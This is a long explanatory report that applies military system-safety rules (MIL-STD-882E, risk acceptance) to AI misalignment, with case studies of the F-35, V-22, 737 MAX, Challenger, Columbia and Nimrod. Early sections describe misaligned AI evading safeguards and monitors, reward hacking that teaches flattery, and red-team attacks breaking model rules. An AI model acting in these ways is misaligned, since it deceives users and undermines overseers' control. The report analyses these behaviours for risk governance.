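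**Safeguards around the model** include filters that block dangerous requests or answers, limits on the tools a model may use, and *steering*, in which engineers adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. These measures belong in the same category as the door switch because they interrupt a harmful sequence. Ziosi and colleagues describe steering and similar controls as brittle and find that they have not yet provided meaningful assurance of safety. Filters can also let harmful behavior through or block legitimate work.

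**Monitoring.** According to Ziosi and colleagues, monitoring mainly helps people detect and escalate problems, and it reduces risk only if they respond in time. It is therefore a warning device. A monitor that automatically shuts the system down would move up to the third step. Speed matters in both cases, as it did for the slow monitor that Carlucci and colleagues described.

A policy forbidding dangerous uses is the AI counterpart of a sign on the cabinet door. It may deter a customer from misusing the system, but it does little to stop the system from pursuing an aim that neither the customer nor the developer intended. Internal procedures, such as requiring two engineers to approve any new permission for an agent, are more relevant to misalignment but still depend on people following them. Misalignment that could kill someone is a Catastrophic hazard, so the standard's advice against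 relying on such measures alone would apply.

### Does the order still hold for AI?

The order is based on the assumption that protection built into a product is the most dependable kind. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that AI developers can yet rank measures by effectiveness in advance, because filtering works on some capabilities and behaviors but not others.

There is even a case for reversing part of the order. An engineer can confirm by inspection that a computer has no network connection, but can't confirm a model's aims by inspecting its parameters. A simple barrier outside the model may therefore be better understood than a sophisticated change inside it. This argument works only for simple barriers, since many filters are themselves trained models with some of the same weaknesses as the model they protect.

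There is also a strong reason to keep the traditional order. Unlike the electricity behind a door switch, a capable misaligned system might look for a way around its safeguards. Those safeguards would have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, possibly by a system that is better than its developers at finding flaws in software. A system without harmful aims would not pose that problem, but it is hard for developers to know whether they have built one.

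### Does alignment training eliminate the hazard?

*Alignment training* is training meant to give a model the aims its developers intend. The table does not assign it to a step because it could reasonably go on either of the top two.

The argument for counting training as elimination is that it determines what the model is, just as the choice of transistors determines what the transmitter is. If the training succeeds completely, the model has no unintended aims, so safety doesn't depend on a device working later or a person remembering a rule. The Department's statement that training cannot eliminate a hazard refers to training people, so it doesn't count against this argument.

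The argument against is that alignment training makes harm less likely by an unknown amount, and nobody can show that the hazard has gone. Ziosi and colleagues give several reasons for doubt, although they do not discuss how the military standard would classify the training. Training on human approval can teach a model to flatter its users instead of telling them the truth. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system learns to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it. Training meant to remove unintended aims can thus create new ones. Experts also struggle to judge a model's work on very hard tasks, such as finding the error in an advanced proof, so their feedback may reward the wrong behavior.

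Testing cannot yet establish that a model will reliably behave as trained. Ziosi and colleagues report that *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, regularly misses failures before release. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. These attacks tricked models into breaking their rules, which is different from a model pursuing an aim of its own, but they show that trained behavior can break down in situations the developers did not cover.

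The standard's definition supports parts of both arguments. A hazard is eliminated when the mishap cannot occur because the hazard is no longer present. The definition doesn't require anyone to know that the hazard is gone. If the hazard is a model's unintended aim, perfect alignment training would therefore eliminate it, even if nobody could prove that the model had no such aims.

But a program also has to justify the rating. The Department of Defense requires it to validate the effectiveness of every measure it selects, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. An inspector can confirm from the new transmitter's circuit diagram that it has no high-voltage supply. Developers have no comparable diagram of a model's aims, and validating any measure on a learned model is hard. Until they can validate alignment training, they have no grounds for rating the hazard Eliminated. The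 training therefore belongs on the second step, design alteration, which is still the best option when elimination is not feasible.

Whether training can eliminate the hazard also depends on how the hazard is worded. If an analyst describes it as "a system that can cause mass harm and whose aims nobody can verify", training alone would not remove it, however well it worked, because the aims would remain unverified. A supporter of alignment training could fairly object that this wording assumes the answer, but other people can check whether the condition it describes is present, as they can with high voltage. Under either wording, a developer could not justify the Eliminated rating today.

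The opposing claim, that the only way to eliminate the hazard is not to build the system, passes the test more easily but is slightly too strong. Mass harm from misalignment requires both a harmful aim and the ability to carry it out, so removing the ability would be enough. A chess program connected to nothing else could not threaten humanity, whatever its aims were. Building a much narrower system can therefore also count as elimination.

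It becomes harder to show that a limit on capability works as systems become more capable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which other systems it interacts with. A developer who tests a model on its own may miss abilities that appear when a customer gives it tools. Near the frontier, then, developers have the same difficulty proving that a capability limit works as they have with alignment training, and not building the system is the only option that clearly avoids this difficulty. But one developer's decision not to build removes only the hazard from that developer's system, which is one reason some people propose a general ban on superintelligence.

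The standard would not require a developer to choose that option. Much of a frontier system's usefulness comes from its general ability, just as a missile depends on propellant to fly. The developer could argue that a narrower system would not perform well enough and move down to the second step, as the radar program could when it rejected the transistor design. The developer would then have to record the alternative and show that its chosen measures worked.

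If alignment training only reduces the risk, a named official still has to take responsibility for accepting what remains. No one would have to do so if the developer could rate the hazard Eliminated because of that training.

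## Who may accept a risk, when and for how long?

The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (DoD Instruction 5000.88, 2020) lists which official accepts each level of risk. MIL-STD-882E does not include this list because the Department leaves the matter to its separate instructions on buying equipment.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | What that official does | Must the user representative concur? |
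|---|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, or the defense acquisition executive | Heads the buying of equipment for one service, or for the whole Department | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer | Oversees a group of related programs, such as a service's fighter aircraft | Yes |
| Medium or Low | Program manager | Runs one program and answers for its cost, schedule and performance | No |

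In the Air Force, for example, the component acquisition executive is normally the assistant secretary for acquisition, a civilian appointed by the president. When several services share a program, officials from the lead service accept the risks. All these officials work in acquisition, the part of the Department that develops and buys equipment, so whoever accepts a risk is also responsible for delivering the system.

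### Deadly hazards that stay with the program manager

The program manager accepts the risk of a deadly hazard rated Improbable, and the user representative does not have to agree. The manager also supervises the lead systems engineer, who is in charge of assessing that risk. Program reviews and decisions to put a system into service must cover every Serious and High risk, but a Medium risk need only appear in the manager's reports at technical reviews.

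The practical reasons for this arrangement are that a large program can have hundreds of hazards, too many for an assistant secretary to study, and that the manager's staff know the system best. But a manager who is short of time or money has a reason to prefer a Medium rating, because accepting a higher risk requires a more senior official's signature and the users might refuse.

Such hazards are not rare. The V-22 Osprey is a military aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like an airplane. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, a December 2025 Navy review listed 16 unresolved V-22 risks that could be catastrophic but that analysts expected to occur less than once in a million flight hours. The fleet had flown about 800,000 hours by late 2024. A hazard just under that limit would have had roughly an even chance of causing a crash in that time,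 but would still have been rated Medium.

Program managers can send a risk to a more senior official for acceptance, but they do not have to. *The US Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2023), from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which covers most of the service's aircraft programs, lets them raise a Medium risk to Serious regardless of the numbers, for example because the issue is highly visible. The center also keeps a database where safety staff at higher headquarters can follow the risks that more senior officials have accepted, but it excludes Medium risks accepted by program managers.

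Who must sign can also depend on what analysts count as the system. The center notes that an engine failure might be a Serious risk for the engine program but only a Medium one for an aircraft with several engines. If the offices disagree on the rating, the center's safety office decides.

### What an acceptance covers

A risk must be accepted before exposure to it. In a 2012 briefing on risk acceptance, Gill explained that a program therefore needs acceptance before each test, or before each series of tests that keeps the same equipment and conditions. The acceptance is valid only for that configuration, way of operating and environment. For example, an official who accepted the risk of flying a prototype over a desert range would not have accepted the risk of landing it on a ship.

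One hazard may therefore need several acceptances. When a system enters service, the official accepts the risk as it stands on that day. The target risk may be lower but can depend on safeguards the program has not yet installed or checked.

The standard, as reproduced on the reference site AcqNotes, calls for a new acceptance if the risk turns out to be either higher or lower than the program thought.

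DoD Instruction 5000.88 sets no expiry date for risk acceptances, so one can last for decades if nobody changes the system or revises the risk estimate. Some organizations add their own deadlines. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), which covers the test center's own facilities, requires a review of High risks every year, risks that the military standard ranks as Serious every two years, and Medium and Low risks every three. Any modification to a system also requires a new assessment and acceptance.

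The test center is less strict about seniority. Its own commander can accept a High risk without consulting anyone outside the center, and only has to notify higher safety offices within five working days. But if a major safeguard depends on human action, analysts may not rate the mishap as less likely than Occasional, because people make errors in safety-critical work between one time in 1,000 and one time in 10. On the standard's matrix, a Catastrophic hazard rated Occasional is still a High risk.

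### Why the Department dropped "residual risk"

Under the 2000 edition of the standard, the Department of Defense required each program to have the appropriate authority accept the residual risk after the program had carried out or exhausted every way of reducing the danger, so acceptance came once, at the end.

Rodriguez gives two reasons why the 2012 edition abandoned the term. First, the Department had required since March 7, 2007 that risks be accepted before any exposure to a known hazard. Testers and crews may face a hazard years before a program finishes its safety work, so a single acceptance at the end would come too late for them. Second, the old concept encouraged programs to "close" a hazard once an official had accepted the residual risk, and engineers then stopped looking for ways to reduce that risk.

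The new edition replaced the term "residual risk" with initial, event and target risk, but the old practice partly survives. Arnold's rules of May 2026 still call for the government to accept "residual risks" after controls are in place. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony to Congress, reported that the V-22 program had closed 45 of the 79 risk assessments it had opened since 2010. In each case, the program had completed its planned measures and accepted the residual risk.

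### How far the users' agreement binds the official

The user representative speaks for the people who will operate the system. DoD Instruction 5000.88 says this person "will provide formal concurrence" before officials decide to accept Serious and High risks. Read literally, this requirement gives the users a veto, because without that concurrence the program has not met a condition for acceptance.

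Gill describes a weaker form of concurrence, in which the users make a recommendation and the authority can still decide against accepting the risk. This clearly allows an official to be more cautious than the users, but it doesn't settle whether an official may accept a risk that the users have rejected. The word "recommendation" suggests that an official may, but the Department's wording suggests otherwise, and the instruction's section on system safety includes no procedure for resolving such a dispute.

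The users' agreement means less if their representative is far junior to the official accepting the risk, since a junior officer might find it hard to refuse a general. Gill recommends that concurrence come from a management level comparable to that of the accepting official. In briefing slides, the U.S. Air Force (2015) was more specific, saying that a general's counterpart should be another general or a senior civilian executive. On joint programs, each participating service provides its own concurrence for Serious and High risks.

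A high-ranking representative is also further from the people in danger. A commander may concur because the aircraft is valuable for military operations, while the crew has no separate say. The arrangement protects crews only if their commanders learn about the risk and tell them, which did not happen with the V-22.

### The F-35 ejection seat

The F-35 fighter is an unusually well-documented example because reporters obtained internal papers on two risk acceptances. In tests in the summer of 2015, the plane's ejection seat rotated light mannequins backward, and the opening parachute then snapped their heads back hard enough to kill a person. Roll Call's *F-35 Ejection Seats Could Endanger Many Pilots* (2015) gave the program's estimates for an ejection at 160 knots, a typical speed for takeoff or landing.

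| Pilot's weight | Estimated chance of fatal injury | Program's rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 136 pounds | 98 percent | High | Barred from flying the F-35 |
| 136 to 165 pounds | 23 percent | Serious | Allowed to fly, with the risk accepted |

Five days later, Roll Call described the 23 percent as the chance of "major injury or death", so the risk of death alone may have been lower.

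In an assessment dated August 27, safety officials from the Navy and Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, said that either someone would have to accept the Serious risk for the heavier group or the services would have to restrict more pilots. On September 14, Lt. Gen. Christopher Bogdan, the program executive officer for the F-35, signed a document saying he was willing to accept the risk. He recommended that the US services and allied air forces do the same.

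The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force sets weight restrictions for F-35 pilots* explained that the service expected a low-speed ejection only once in 100,000 flight hours and had accepted similar risks with earlier seats. Multiplying that rate by the 23 percent gives about 2.3 deaths or major injuries per million flight hours for pilots in this weight range. Under the thresholds the Life Cycle Management Center published in 2023, that probability is Remote, and a deadly hazard with a Remote probability is a Serious risk. The rate for the lightest pilots is 9.8 per million, just short of High on the same thresholds. The program rated their risk High, so it may have used a different scale.

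The ban on the lightest pilots affected one person. Extending it to 165 pounds could have excluded many more, since about 27 percent of Air Force officers fell into the range that the program rated Serious. The program had little evidence for where to set the limit. Officials told Roll Call that nobody had tested a mannequin heavier than 136 pounds, so the program had estimated the risk to heavier pilots from tests of lighter mannequins. Some officials feared that the new, heavier helmet might also endanger pilots weighing up to 199 pounds.

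The program kept working on the seat after the risk was accepted. It added a head support and a switch to delay the parachute for light pilots, and developed a lighter helmet. The Air Force lifted its weight restriction in May 2017. But the changed equipment needed a new risk assessment, and this time the experts disagreed about the rating.

Roll Call's *Safety Experts* (2017) reported on the resulting document, dated May 1. The Air Force's technical airworthiness authority, its top specialists on aircraft safety, rated the risk of head and neck injury as Serious for pilots of up to 150 pounds ejecting from an aircraft that was spinning or falling out of control. Engineers had studied such ejections only through component tests and computer models. The authority predicted that 22 pilots would suffer "minor/major/fatal injuries" over the fleet's life of about 50 years. That total includes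 minor injuries, so it is not a forecast of 22 deaths.

The specialists wanted nine to twelve months of further tests, costing at least $1 million. The program office considered the risk low and refused. A spokesman argued that the tests would not be cost-effective and that the rating reflected a lack of validated analysis rather than an unsafe seat. Lt. Gen. John Thompson, who commanded the Life Cycle Management Center, nevertheless accepted the risk as Serious.

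The dispute shows the value of having someone outside the program rate the risk. If the program office's view had prevailed, no general would have had to sign. Because of the specialists' rating, a senior officer had to acknowledge the danger in writing, but the program could still decline to run the tests. The rating also did not keep the public informed. Two weeks later, Air Force officials told reporters that the changes had essentially solved the problem.

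### Grounding a fleet or accepting the risk for a time

A program that discovers a hazard after its system enters service has to stop using the system or find an official who will accept the risk. Gill writes that grounding a fleet is generally unacceptable to the forces that need it. The users and the accepting official should then set a period for funding and making the repair. Meanwhile, the program should immediately introduce warnings, procedures, training or protective equipment, even if these reduce the risk only a little.

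A program can also ground part of a fleet. Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) manages the V-22 aircraft for three services. Its *V-22 Joint Program Issues Bulletin to Restrict Flights* (2023) announced a time limit on a part next to the clutch. Aircraft with a part over the limit could not fly normally until mechanics replaced it. The clutch sometimes slipped and then suddenly re-engaged, which could destroy the transmission. According to The Air Current's account of the Navy review, the program had first seen this in 2010 and rated it Serious, but had no effective protection against the worst credible outcome until 2023. A crash caused by the fault killed five Marines in June 2022.

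The aircraft's gears had another fault. Tiny impurities in the steel, called inclusions, can start a crack. The Air Current reported in August 2024 that the program and the manufacturer had known of these inclusions since 2011, and that the manufacturer's engineers had assessed the danger in 2014, 2020 and 2022. Their estimates ranged from Improbable to Remote, depending on how the aircraft flew and what the engineers assumed. One key assumption was that pilots would land promptly after a warning of metal chips in the gearbox oil.

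Pilots did not know about that assumption because the program office had not shared the assessments widely. The flight manual gave them considerable freedom to keep flying after a chip warning. In November 2023, a crew off Japan had flown for 49 minutes after the first warning when the gearbox failed, killing all eight people on board. Investigators suspected an inclusion but could not prove it from the damaged gear. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025) reported that the manufacturing problem dated from 2006 and that the program office had not formally assessed or accepted the risk until March 2024, so people had been flying with the risk for years without the acceptance that the rules require.

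The services grounded the fleet for about three months after the crash and paused flights again in December 2024, after another gear failed. This time they knew what they were accepting. The Air Current reported the figures from a Navy assessment dated December 17, 2024:

| Estimate | Catastrophic failures per million flight hours |
|---|---|
| Upper bound, from the weight and number of critical gears | 7.45 |
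| Observed, from one crash and two near misses | 3.75 |
| Limit between Remote and Improbable | 1 |
| Usual maximum for certifying a military aircraft | 0.1 |

Purer steel should reduce gear failures of this kind by 85 percent. The Navy applied that reduction to the upper bound of the failure rate, which leaves about 1.1 failures per million hours, so it expected the risk to stay Serious "for the foreseeable future". Using the observed rate instead would leave about 0.6, which would make the risk Medium and let the program manager decide whether to accept it. Marine, Air Force and Navy commanders signed acknowledgments of the assessment, and flights resumed within days. Aircraft whose gearboxes had flown fewer hours had extra restrictions, since most of these failures happen early in a gear's life.

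The V-22's wider record is less encouraging than these cases about whether temporary acceptance works once officials have the facts. Moldafsky found 28 unresolved risks specific to the aircraft, with a median age of about nine years. Air Force Times (2025) reported the GAO's finding that eight Serious risks had been open for a median of 10 years and 18 Medium ones for nearly nine. The Navy review counted differently and found 12 open risks in the Catastrophic and Remote cell alone. Six of those had already led to 74 events in flight, three of which were catastrophic.

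A risk can stay open for reasons other than neglect. The program keeps some assessments open to watch for trends, and the GAO excluded six general aviation dangers, such as bird strikes, from its count of 28. Some repairs are also difficult and expensive, and three services with fleets of very different sizes have to pay for them. But the Navy review concluded that the program had often identified risks without actively working to resolve them. Dropping the idea of closed hazards was supposed to keep engineers looking for improvements, but a hazard can also stay open for a decade with little done about it.

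No one had to act when a repair fell behind schedule. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that the Department had not settled who was responsible for ensuring that known risks were resolved. The Department agreed with GAO's five recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026. NAVAIR maintains that the V-22 is airworthy under its current controls and that action plans are under way. The Navy has also told program executive officers to review all their programs' risks every year. According to the Inquirer, the military does not expect to fix the gear and clutch problems fully until 2033 and 2034.

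### The reorganization of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the Pentagon announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers. The new executives have more authority over the money and decisions for a group of programs, so they can deliver weapons faster. The U.S. Air Force converted its first five portfolios in January 2026 and had named executives for all 17 by July 4.

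The Air Force's announcement does not mention safety risks. DoD Instruction 5000.88, as issued in 2020, assigns the acceptance of Serious risks to the "program executive officer-level", not only to people who hold that title. A portfolio acquisition executive therefore probably accepts them now, while High risks still go to the component acquisition executive and Medium and Low risks to the program manager.

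If so, the reorganization changes the signer's position more than the level at which the decision is made. The official deciding whether a Serious risk is worth taking would have a stronger mandate for speed, but also more control over budgets, which could make it easier to pay for a repair. Five of the 17 Air Force executives are colonels, three ranks below the lieutenant generals who accepted the F-35 risks. The Air Force matches the user representative's rank to the accepting official's, so the person entitled to object could also be a colonel.

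## How do other industries decide on catastrophic risks, and what did their accidents teach?

The US military lets a sufficiently senior official accept almost any risk. Civil aviation, NASA and the British armed forces have each used a different arrangement, and official inquiries have examined how each one failed.

| Arrangement | Test for the worst hazards | Who decides | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
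| Civil aviation | A limit on probability, and no single failure may be enough | The regulator, largely through the manufacturer's staff | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 |
| NASA | A backup for each critical part, unless NASA grants a waiver | Managers; since Columbia, independent specialists and the crew must also agree | Challenger, 1986; Columbia, 2003 | 14 |
| British military aviation | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | A project team in 2006; a duty holder today | Nimrod, 2006 | 14 |

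### Civil aviation fixes the criterion in a rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners. Its current rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the combined working lives of all airplanes of that type. The figures in the last column come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

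| Severity | Effect of the failure | Required likelihood | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths among other people aboard | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |

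One passenger's death would be Hazardous here, although it would reach the top category of MIL-STD-882E.

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours from all system failures combined. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The figure of 100 was a guess, but the method deals with the problem Clemens raised, that many small risks can add up to a large one. Some researchers want numerical limits for AI as well.

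The ban on single failures applies no matter how reliable a part is estimated to be. If one broken part could bring down the airplane, the manufacturer has to provide a backup. The ban was added to the general rule in 2024. Before that, it appeared in guidance and in rules for particular systems, such as flight controls. The new rule also covers backups that have failed without anyone noticing. If two failures together would cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding another backup is impractical and that the probability of the hidden failure being present is at most 1 in 1,000.

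No manager can accept the risk of a failure that breaks these limits, although the FAA can grant exemptions. But the limits apply only if someone has rated the failure as catastrophic.

### Why Boeing rated the 737 MAX software as Major

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing all 157. Both airplanes were new Boeing 737 MAX 8s. In each case, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency.

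Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up when it was already high. The software countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It also made the airplane handle enough like the previous 737 that pilots would not need simulator training. The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

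In late 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to study what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer by mistake. It rated this failure as Major for normal flight because it expected pilots to notice the movement, pull back on the control column and then correct the stabilizer with a switch. Boeing assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, as FAA guidance allowed.

In the simulation, Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. This left out the warnings that a real sensor fault set off. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many warnings at once would affect the pilots.

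The pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air jet's last flight before the crash, with the same fault, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations of MCAS to cut power to the stabilizer, even with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times but never identified the problem. By the end, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, over the regulatory limit of 75.

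In March 2016, after the first assessment, Boeing also made MCAS more powerful, increasing the maximum stabilizer movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could take it to the limit. Boeing reviewed the hazard and kept the rating of Major.

KNKT's report contradicts itself on whether Boeing simulated the full 2.5 degrees of movement after this change. One part describes a low-speed simulator test of the full movement, which Boeing rated as only Minor, but KNKT states in its analysis that no simulation reached 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not simulate repeated activations. Its pilots and engineers had discussed them and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that a crew would fully correct each one.

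Because Boeing rated the failure as Major, it did not have to produce a fault tree (a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it), and MCAS could depend on one sensor. KNKT argues that Boeing should have rated the failure as Hazardous, which would generally have meant using two sensors.

A probability limit alone might not have been enough. Boeing reported 25 false stall warnings, mostly from these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one in 10 million hours. A single sensor therefore came close to meeting the limit for a Hazardous failure. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the principle against single failures would have required a second sensor whatever the failure rate.

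### What part delegation played

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorizes manufacturers to appoint employees who make many decisions on its behalf. Boeing received this authority in 2009. KNKT quotes a 2011 government audit that found such employees had made about 90 percent of the decisions on whether one manufacturer's new aircraft complied with the rules.

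Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing's mistakes and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Critics of delegation told Congress that it created a conflict of interest, but the head of the FAA maintained that the certification system was "not broken", according to Good Morning America.

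Delegation probably doesn't explain the original rating. Boeing took its assumptions about pilots from FAA guidance, and an FAA engineer following that guidance could have reached the same rating. Delegation mattered more when the design changed. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger stabilizer movement and updated one technical description, but not the stabilizer's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. The Major rating also gave them less reason to check, because the FAA reserves direct involvement for safety-critical decisions.

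Boeing had commercial reasons to avoid a more serious rating. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes pressure on Boeing to compete with the Airbus A320neo by cutting costs and keeping to the production schedule. Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the committee found that Boeing withheld from the FAA the result of a test in which a Boeing pilot had judged an MCAS failure "catastrophic".

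The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. On November 7, 2018, it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognize the fault and which switches to use. This was a procedure, the lowest step in the military's order of precedence. An FAA analysis from that December, made public a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came four months after the first. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches, but the airplane was already badly out of balance. They seem to have restored the power that the switches had cut, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

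Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed. A December 2020 law kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf.

### Challenger and the waived O-rings

NASA required the space shuttle's critical systems to survive at least one failure. If a part could not meet that requirement, managers could grant a *waiver*, a formal decision to fly anyway.

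The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. That June, a presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, where hot gas had escaped past a pair of rubber seals called O-rings.

NASA's hazard records had described this accident before it happened. NASA first rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, the second O-ring. Tests then showed that the joint could flex under pressure at ignition and leave the second ring unable to seal. In December 1982, NASA changed the rating to Criticality 1, meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. The entry listed the likely result as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. The joint no longer met NASA's requirement, and headquarters approved a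 waiver in March 1983.

The new rating had little effect. Some managers and engineers went on treating the second ring as a backup, and some documents still listed the joint as 1R. Hot gas damaged O-rings on several flights. On a flight in April 1985, one seal failed completely and its backup was damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, then imposed a *launch constraint*, which should have stopped further flights until NASA had dealt with the problem, but he waived it for each of the next six flights. The commission found that the senior managers who approved Challenger's launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

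The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the rubber seals in the booster joints worked poorly when cold. They did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch, which took place at about 36 degrees. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to the discussion, and the officials who made the final decision did not hear about the engineers' objections.

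NASA was also trying to fly far more often, with a goal of 24 launches a year by 1990. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers tended to put it at about 1 in 100. Of the 135 shuttle missions flown, two ended in the loss of the shuttle, or about 1 in 68.

### Columbia and independent technical authority

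Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report in August 2003.

NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, yet foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights for which the board had pictures. The shuttles kept returning safely, so managers came to regard foam strikes as an accepted risk and then as a matter for maintenance between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers chose not to classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again. Instead, they asked for a study, due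 after Columbia's launch. A presentation to the next flight readiness review called the tank safe to fly with "no added risk".

Schedule pressure played a part again. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers turned down or dropped the requests.

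The board also looked at the shuttle's other waivers. About 4,200 entries on the list of critical items described failures that could have destroyed the vehicle and killed the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,200 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements. Only this authority could waive them, so the shuttle program could no longer waive its own safety requirements. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

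NASA divided this role among its engineering, safety and medical organizations. Its program management requirements (NPR 7120.5F, issued in 2021) now involve several parties in any decision to accept a risk to human life:

- The technical authority must concur, on technical grounds alone.
- The safety organization must agree that the risk is acceptable.
- The people who will take the risk must formally consent, or an official spokesperson may do so for them, along with their supervisors.
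- The program manager must formally accept the risk.

The crew's consent is therefore required, although individual astronauts might not give it in person. The US military requires its user representative's agreement only for Serious and High risks.

The new arrangement was soon tested. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded that they opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off some parts of its tank. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway. The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But unlike the managers who launched Challenger, he had heard the objections and was accountable for overruling them.

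### Britain's test of reasonable practicability

British law requires employers to reduce risks to people as far as reasonably practicable. Engineers usually call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

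Suppose an aircraft carries 14 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fire in its remaining life. A modification would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented | 14 × 0.0009 | 0.0126 |
| Value, at £2 million per death prevented | 0.0126 × £2 million | £25,200 |
| Most the operator should pay, if "gross" means ten times the value | 10 × £25,200 | £252,000 |

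The law sets no fixed multiple, and ten is at the high end of what analysts use. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for almost any worker, whatever the cost of reducing it. For a single accident that could kill 50 or more people, it suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

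The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of the risk. If analysts had put the chance of a fire at one in a million, the same modification would have been worth at most about £250, and the operator could have rejected it in good faith.

### Nimrod and its safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009), he concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct next to a fuel tank. The danger had built up over decades as designers added the duct, then a cooling system that used it, and later equipment for refueling in flight.

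The Ministry of Defence had paid for a study that should have found this. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team prepared a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the aircraft was acceptably safe. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

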